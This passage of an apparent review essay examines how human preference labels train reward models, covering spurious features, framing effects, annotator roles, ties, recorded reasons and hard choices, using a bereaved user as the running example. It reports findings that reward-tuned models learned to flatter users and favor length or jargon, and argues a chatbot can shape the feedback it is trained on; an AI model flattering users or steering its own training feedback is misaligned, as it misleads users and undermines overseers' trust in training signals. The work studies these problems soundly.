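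A reward model can also learn to favor a feature that merely accompanies what the annotator wanted. Our annotator chose B because it set out the next few tasks, but B is also a numbered list. If most of the replies that meet her standard are lists, a model can predict her labels by favoring lists. It would learn the same thing from a colleague who was just impressed by the format. Trained on either person's labels, the model would then favor a list even as a reply to the woman whose brother was killed.

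Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied this kind of learning for lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges with the majority choice of three people. The models disagreed with the people in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12).

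Part of the explanation is in the training data. Where only one reply in a pair was a list, the labels favored it 65.5% of the time, and where only one used jargon, they favored it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon comes with other qualities, such as expertise, and annotators may have been rewarding those. When the researchers isolated the jargon, people liked it less than the training labels had suggested, but the reward models still favored it. By contrast, both the models and people strongly favored lists, and they disagreed in only about 15% of cases.

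Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on extra pairs in which the rejected reply had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the biggest improvements for vagueness and jargon, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The retraining taught the models to score lists lower, even where people apparently had good reason to like them. A developer who doesn't know why annotators favored a feature can't tell how much to correct for it.

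A reward model that favors long replies didn't necessarily learn to do so from annotators. In Wu's clean reward model, the correlation between length and score was 0.16. After Wu swapped half the labels, which made them pure noise, the rank correlation was 0.39. Those labels contained no information about length, so the pattern must have come from the model or the training process. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 for an ordinary reward model on its preference pairs.

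Participants do favor longer replies when length varies, though. For the original PRISM ratings, researchers had told the chatbots to stay under 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing people. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues tuned a model on those ratings, its replies still came out longer. In the follow-up experiment, every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by 1.57. The tuned models also flattered users more and acted more like friends, by about half a point on ten-point scales scored by another AI model. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with these traits, even after the researchers accounted for length. The ratings can't show whether participants truly like being flattered or like it only until someone points it out.

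### Would a better noise model be enough?

A statistician might reply that this is a familiar problem, and that if answers depend on the annotator, the item or the wording, the model can include terms for them. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the strongest defense of current practice, and they accept that such models exist. Whether these models help depends on their assumptions and the available data.

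The simplest corrections for label noise assume that labels are swapped at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for a known probability, ε, that any label is swapped. In effect, it replaces an observed share p with (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, the original 75% for A becomes 81%, and the reward gap grows from 1.10 to 1.47. Under the new wording, 40% becomes 37.5%, and the gap goes from −0.41 to −0.51. If the annotators are followers, the correction makes the model more confident in whatever preference the framing produced.

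Adding a term for each annotator is more promising. With enough answers per person, it can distinguish people with different settled views from people who are all unsure. But keepers would look like people with settled views, and in practice there are too few answers per person. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict PRISM participants' choices in held-out conversations, information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all participants together improved it by 1.11. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also found only a marginal gain from tuning a model to each person's ratings rather than to everyone's.

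The best version of the objection builds framing into the model. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) does this for shoppers who see some products displayed, recommended or labeled as bestsellers. In the model, a product's value to a shopper can depend on whether it is framed, and researchers can check the model's predictions against shoppers' choices. But using the model requires a record of which products were framed, which a shop has but a preference dataset usually lacks.

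Response times could supply some of the missing information. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) describes how they can help determine which of two framings leads most people to the option they truly prefer. The method requires an assumption about how framing affects response speed, for instance that the effect is the same for everyone who chooses the favored option under either framing. It also assumes that people have a true preference that framing can distort.

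Ghafouri and colleagues reply partly by citing their finding that inconsistent harm ratings leaned permissive, though the rating scale may have caused some of that lean. They argue more convincingly that a model which places every kind of answer on one scale of noise can't distinguish answers with no information about values from answers that are informative only while the framing stays the same.

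Without either a record of the framing or repeated answers from the same people, the four groups produce identical data, so no model can distinguish them, however many terms it has. If framings are randomly assigned and recorded, the objection is right about prediction, because a good model could learn that 75% of new annotators will choose A under one wording and 40% under the other.

The developer would still have to decide which of those figures to use, because the bereaved user's message arrives without annotation instructions. The choice doesn't matter for settled people, since they give the same judgment under either wording. Followers' judgments depend on the wording, so there is no third figure, free of framing, that a better model could recover.

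## Whether such judgments can serve as ground truth

A developer who finds that 75% of annotators choose reply A under one wording and 40% under another can't tell from the data which figure to use. The choice depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, or supply evidence about some fact. They can also exercise authority, in which case their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. A judgment formed on the spot has a different status in each role.

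### Extending the designers' judgment

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its annotators stood in for its researchers. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. If an annotator in this role decides that helping someone after a death means offering practical steps, and the researchers would have chosen sympathy, her label is a mistake and they can overrule it, however well she reasoned.

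But the designers may never have thought about bereaved users either, in which case they have no view for her to match. OpenAI's researchers answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and they probably decided some of them only when asked. An annotator's label can likewise serve as a proposal. If the designers read her reason and adopt her standard, other annotators' labels can then be right or wrong by it. If nobody reads her reason, the reward model still learns from the label, and the company ends up with a policy that nobody in charge chose.

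### Supplying evidence

If an annotator had not decided what she wanted from a reply before she saw the question, she had no earlier preference between the replies to report. Her label shows what she decided under that wording, which is seldom what the developer wanted to find out.

Her judgment may still be evidence of something else. Jurors form their views during the trial, and their verdict can be good evidence of guilt. Similarly, careful annotators may be good at predicting facts, such as whether bereaved people who receive a list of tasks cope better that week. The usual argument for pooling such predictions is Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that people judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each of 101 annotators has a 60% chance of being right, the majority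 will be right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading phrase in the instructions lowers everyone's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, and adding more annotators will lower that figure further.

The fact in question can also be what a community thinks. Coyne says a developer should then recruit a representative group and keep the proportions of people giving each answer instead of taking the majority's answer. This works if people already have views, but if most are undecided, the survey measures their response to one wording of the question.

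Some questions have neither a factual answer nor one set by a shared social standard, and reasonable people persistently disagree about them. Coyne thinks human judgments should not be treated as evidence of a correct answer to such questions. Whether to offer comfort or practical help first after a death may be partly a question of this kind, although the effects of each reply are matters of fact.

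When collecting the HH-RLHF data, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne classes the workers' judgments as evidence because the researchers hoped to benefit from the wisdom of crowds. But a worker who interprets such open terms for herself may be deciding what they will mean. Coyne also says that answers to sufficiently open and difficult cases are better described as exercises of authority.

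### Exercising authority

If someone has the authority to decide a question, her judgment is no worse for being formed only when the question came up. Legislators often have to settle questions on which nobody had a view before, and the validity of their decisions depends on whether they have the standing to make them.

Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority just because she is an annotator. A group of annotators might have it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees, at least implicitly, to be bound by what they decide. Their decision must also be a reasonable reading of the term, so they couldn't rule that insulting the bereaved is helpful.

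Little annotation meets these conditions. Companies often recruit workers for their skill or their agreement with the designers, and in most datasets only one person judges each pair. Even with a representative panel, the company would still write the instructions. If adding "clear next steps" to them turns a 75% majority for A into a 60% majority for B, whoever added the phrase had more influence than any member of the panel. A fair procedure would at least present both considerations to everyone before they vote.

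Coyne also warns about companies that describe annotators as representatives or independent experts while keeping control of the outcome. Responsibility for a harmful output may then seem to pass to the annotators, though the company still holds most of it.

Annotators often can't tell which role they have. OpenAI told its annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean according to company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why annotators agree so little. The ambiguity also means that labels in the same dataset can have different status. He recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. Designers would decide on tone, annotators with relevant knowledge would check medication doses, and a representative group would decide when a chatbot should take a stance on political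 controversies. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts toward the final score.

### Whose end was settled

When our annotator works out what helping a bereaved person requires, she checks the answer against her other ends, remembering her father's death and the friend who sent a list. She is specifying her own end of helping, but the user has to live with the result. Because the user has different ends and experiences, the specification can pass all four tests and still suit them badly.

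*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators' choices usually don't express their own preferences as users of the system. An annotator judges whether a reply is good of its kind, for example whether it follows the instructions or avoids harm. She can choose the better of two replies to a grieving stranger even if she would never want to receive one like it herself.

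Unlike the annotator, a user who rates her own conversation has the problem herself and receives the reply. If she realizes while rating it that she wanted a list, she has decided what her goal is, and nobody has a better claim to decide that. But her rating may also help train a reward model that scores replies to everyone else, and she has no more standing than the annotator to decide what the next bereaved person needs. A developer could use her rating to adapt the system to her, or count it as one rating among many.

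People don't always give stable answers about what they want for themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two replies they would prefer to receive. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where a participant had called one reply "much better". That makes sense for a test of accuracy, but it leaves out the cases in which people were most likely still working out what they wanted.

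A developer could also recruit annotators who have recently lost a parent. Coyne notes that people in a particular situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. These annotators' judgments would be better evidence of what users in the same position need, though they too would be remembering their own loss while judging a reply about someone else's.

### Discretion in applying principles

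*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who have to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. It measures how much freedom annotators have and how they use it. For pairs of replies from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the researchers had GPT-4o decide which reply better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty".

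The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that weren't neutral favored the same reply, or all were neutral. When the principles favored one reply, human annotators chose the other in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF they did so in 14% to 20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or the replies in general. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

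That goes beyond what they measured. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers borrowed one from another project. An annotator's choice would count as arbitrary if the reason for it was good but not on the list, or if the annotator understood "cruelty" differently from GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o had also interpreted the principles, it is unsurprising that its own choices between the replies went against them less than 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge this bias, and that applying even a single principle can take discretion.

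The measure also can't detect a specification. GPT-4o might well rate both replies to the bereaved user as equally helpful and neither as cruel. Buyl and colleagues would then say that no known principle explains the annotator's choice, but she can explain it by saying that this user asked what to do. She has made "be helpful" more definite for a kind of case without adding a 22nd principle.

The researchers also counted how often the labels agreed with each principle when principles conflicted, and used the counts to rank the principles. Two reward models that they trained on HH-RLHF largely reproduced this ranking, reversing only 14% and 21% of pairs of principles. The language models that they then trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, slightly more than before the training. So annotators' priorities can carry over to the reward model but not to the system that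 people use, which matters to anyone who wants annotators to have authority. This evidence is indirect, however, because the researchers asked the language models to compare replies and did not examine the replies the models wrote. When all the principles favored the same reply, one of the two models chose the other reply about two-thirds of the time, so it may just have been bad at comparing.

Judges have to publish their reasons and follow precedent, and a higher court can reverse them. An annotator's label has no such controls, and Buyl and colleagues want datasets to record how annotators reached their decisions.

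### The case against preferences, and the case for them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to build on, because people construct them from values and reasons. In their model of decisions, a person evaluates the options by each concept she cares about, such as honesty or helpfulness, combines the evaluations as far as they can be combined, and then chooses. A label records only the choice. If one annotator picks B because it is practical and another because it is short, their labels agree on this pair but may differ on the next. Someone who knows only their choices can't extend them to new cases in a way both would endorse. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that current training treats people's preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone.

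Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train an AI system to meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. But "good assistant" is as open to interpretation as "helpful", so somebody will still have to decide what it requires after a death. They also expect developers to keep collecting human judgments. They think RLHF already teaches models an approximate standard, and that people are mistaken only in describing it as a way to satisfy preferences. A developer who agreed with them could keep collecting the same labels but would ask different questions about them.

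There is a good case for continuing to rely on preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make part of it themselves. They point out that people are usually willing to trade one value against another in narrow settings without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. A single score can represent such preferences reasonably well. It is also compact and applies to new cases, whereas a long list of individual comparisons would give little guidance about a reply nobody had judged.

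Comparisons also cost little to collect, and people can often recognize a bad reply before they can say what is wrong with it. In many pairs one reply is plainly better, and it hardly matters whether the annotator had thought about the question before. The bereavement request is close to the least favorable example for preferences, and annotators' disagreement about condolences is a poor reason to discard labels that penalize false statements.

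### Letting annotators say they have not decided

The simplest reform is to stop forcing people to choose. Existing practice varies. In an evaluation of its *Command A* model, Cohere let annotators choose "Tie" and counted each tie as half a win (*Command A*, 2025). The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024) allowed ties but told annotators to use them "sparingly, only if you really can't decide". In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could answer "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge", and nobody asked them to force a preference.

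For NVIDIA's dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to prefer one reply unless neither was valid. The researchers wanted to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences. There is some evidence that such differences existed, since annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs whose replies had the same helpfulness rating. But there was no comparison group that could choose a tie, so we don't know how many of these preferences annotators would have expressed without being forced to choose.

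The researchers later discarded many of the forced choices. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. They dropped 10% of pairs because even these answers were too far apart, and 22% because the average was close to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of the final dataset's reliability comes from leaving out the pairs that divided people. Leaving them out suits a developer who wants clear examples of the designers' standard, but under the authority role it would be like discarding close votes.

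Not allowing ties can also distort the scores. Suppose that of 100 people who judge the bereavement pair, 60 prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 20 haven't decided. The gap between the scores depends on how the undecided 20 are counted.

| Treatment of the 20 undecided people | Share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developer leaves them out | 75% | 1.10 |
| They have to choose, and split evenly | 70% | 0.85 |
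| They have to choose, and the wording leads them all to A | 80% | 1.39 |
| They have to choose, and the wording leads them all to B | 60% | 0.41 |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses simulated data to argue for a similar conclusion. If people would sometimes call a tie but the form doesn't let them, the reward model estimates the strength of their preferences incorrectly.

A tie button doesn't fully solve the problem, because "equally good" is itself a judgment. An annotator who sees that the replies are on a par doesn't think they are equally good, and neither does one who hasn't worked out what helping requires. A better form would have separate options for "equally good", "I can't tell which is better" and "it depends on what this person wants". When annotators chose the last option, a developer would know to find out more about the user. However, tired annotators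 would have more ways to avoid thinking. A developer could estimate how often this happens by including some pairs in which one reply is plainly better and counting how many annotators decline to choose.

### Recording reasons

NVIDIA's annotators also had to write down why they preferred a reply, which let Wang and colleagues test whether reasons improve a reward model. They trained one version to write a justification before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. They tested both on RewardBench, a collection of almost 3,000 pairs of replies with one marked as better. The version trained on justifications scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for the version trained only on verdicts.

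The researchers suggest that a model may infer why people prefer a reply more effectively than it can learn this from their explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 training examples, with reasons written in free-form prose, and that a larger or more structured collection might give a different result.

The test was also unlikely to show the benefit of reasons, because a model that has learned the annotator's reason and one that has learned a superficial feature will make the same choice on most pairs. A fairer test would use pairs on which the two models disagree.

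Asking people to explain their choices also has drawbacks. The choice blindness experiments showed how easily people explain a choice they never made, so a reason written after choosing may not be why the person chose. Writing it down could also make them stick to the choice, as accepting a swapped face did in Johansson and colleagues' experiment. Requiring an explanation might therefore turn a passing choice into a lasting preference. Asking for criteria before the choice would avoid false explanations, but it would also encourage people to adopt criteria they didn't have.

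### Turning reasons into principles

Developers can also use reasons to write principles for a model to follow. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) shows why labels alone are a poor basis for this. In one pair from NVIDIA's data, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask what this means, and annotators preferred the longer one. The recorded reason was that the shorter reply asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might instead infer a principle in favor of detail.

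Their method has a language model rewrite annotators' reasons as general principles, groups similar ones, summarizes each group, and keeps those that best predict the annotators' choices. These principles form half of a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. The other half comes from statements PRISM participants wrote about how AI should behave. The researchers compared the whole list with one that an earlier method inferred from labels alone. Of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the new list and 10 the old one. Forty preferred the new list as a set of rules for AI in general.

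The preference for the new list may be due mostly to the general PRISM statements rather than the annotators' reasons. All 70 of the comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the new list, and these topics were much more common in the PRISM statements than in the reasons. A list based only on reasons would have separated the two effects. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for those from either list, except that they rated the old list's principles as slightly fairer.

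The method has a more specific problem with judgments that people form on the spot. Bell and colleagues have the model generalize reasons because many mention a particular prompt or are otherwise too narrow. But a specification is supposed to be narrow, and generalizing could easily turn "Set out the next few tasks when someone newly bereaved asks what to do" into "give clear, actionable steps", which is the mistake our annotator would want to avoid in the next case.

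The scoring formula also works against narrow principles:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

A principle about bereavement that applies to three comparisons and predicts all of them correctly scores 3/12, or 0.25. A vague principle that applies to 1,000 comparisons and predicts 600 correctly scores 600/1,009, or about 0.59. Adding 9 to the number of comparisons protects against principles that look good by luck, but it also removes careful rules for rare situations.

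Bell and colleagues say their principles are only candidates, because the people whose reasons went into them never saw the results. They want developers to check with the people affected before using a list of principles. This check could also help show which judgments were specifications. An annotator who reads the principle a program derived from her reason can say that it matches what she meant, or that it leaves out the fact that the user had asked.

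### Letting people revisit their answers

If annotators work out their standards as they go, their early labels may not reflect the standards they finish with. A developer could let them return to those labels at the end, but that may not be enough, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants rarely went back when they had the chance. It might work better to show an annotator two of her judgments that seem to conflict and ask whether she wants to change one or explain the difference. This is close to the procedure Richardson recommends.

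None of the researchers discussed so far has compared a reward model trained on revised answers with one trained on the originals. The closest trial is Google's *Agile Deliberation*, in which moderators who worked through borderline images got slightly better classifiers. But those moderators were defining their own category, and an annotator who is supposed to follow company policy might move further from it when she revises her answers.

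Revision also creates pressure to look consistent. One developer who used EvalGen marked outputs as bad solely to match earlier grades. An annotator who sees her conflicting judgments side by side may do the same, especially if she thinks the company is checking up on her. Letting her keep both without explaining why would help, as would saving the original answers so that researchers can see what changed.

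Each of these additions changes the question. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. NVIDIA's procedure may be an example. Its annotators rated each reply for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities before comparing the two replies, and their preferences closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.90). The ratings may have captured what the annotators cared about, but they may also have influenced the choice. Someone who has just given reply A a 4 and reply B a 3 has an obvious reason to choose A, and someone who has just rated five qualities is less likely to think of a sixth.

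Kanwal and Tran add that an AI system can influence the feedback its developers train it on. If a chatbot answers every hard question with a list, users may come to expect lists and rate them highly, and the next version will produce more of them. Their argument is theoretical, but it counts against treating users' ratings as an independent check on a system those users talk to every day.

A developer can run a randomized framing test on a richer form, but she can't judge the form by whether it leaves preferences unchanged, since no form is neutral. A framing test takes time and money, so it is probably worth running only for the kinds of request where the wording turns out to matter.

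### Returning hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing AI systems to recognize when a person's options are on a par and to bring in a human at that point. She objects that current designs don't allow for such cases. A reward model that scores A at 4.31 and B at 4.29 will rank A higher, although the difference may mean nothing.

A system could also break near ties at random, and Chang thinks this is sometimes fine. If we don't know which option is better, or can't compare them, or the relevant concept is vague, nothing about the options rules out tossing a coin. But she holds that how the options compare never makes it permissible to settle a hard choice that way, because a person can commit to one option and so give herself a reason to choose it. According to Cheng's report of a talk by Chang, even an accurate prediction of that commitment is no substitute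 for it, because unless the person actually commits, her values and the machine's will diverge. In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang warned that on the present path "we are definitely going to get AI misalignment".

In the bereaved user's case, then, neither the annotator nor the company should make the commitment. If comfort and practical help really are on a par, the choice belongs to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They think a good assistant should accept that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision, and not pretend to know which option is best.

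They also mention representing such cases by giving each option a range of values instead of a single score. Suppose A's range is 3 to 6 and B's is 4 to 7. Because the ranges overlap, the system doesn't rank the replies. If adding a useful phone number to B raises its range by 0.1, the ranges still overlap, so a small improvement doesn't decide the ranking as it would with single scores. Chang would not be fully satisfied, because a range can equally represent uncertainty or options that can't be compared, and she thinks hard choices are different from both.

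Nobody seems to have tested Chang's proposal. Existing labels can't identify hard choices, because an even split between A and B can have several other causes. Her small-improvement argument suggests a way to collect better data. A researcher could find annotators who decline to rank A and B, then add the phone number to B. Those who had thought the replies equally good should now choose B. Those who agree that the number improves B but still won't rank it above A may be facing a hard choice, or may not yet have decided what help requires. Asking them what they would need to know to choose could help distinguish these two cases.

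Returning choices to users also has drawbacks. Few people want to answer a question about their priorities every time they ask for advice, and someone whose parent died this morning may be the last person who should have to. The question also frames the decision. "Would you like practical steps, or would you rather talk?" suggests that the user can't have both, and leaves out anything else they might need. A chatbot could instead say something kind, mention the one or two tasks that can't wait, and offer to continue with either.
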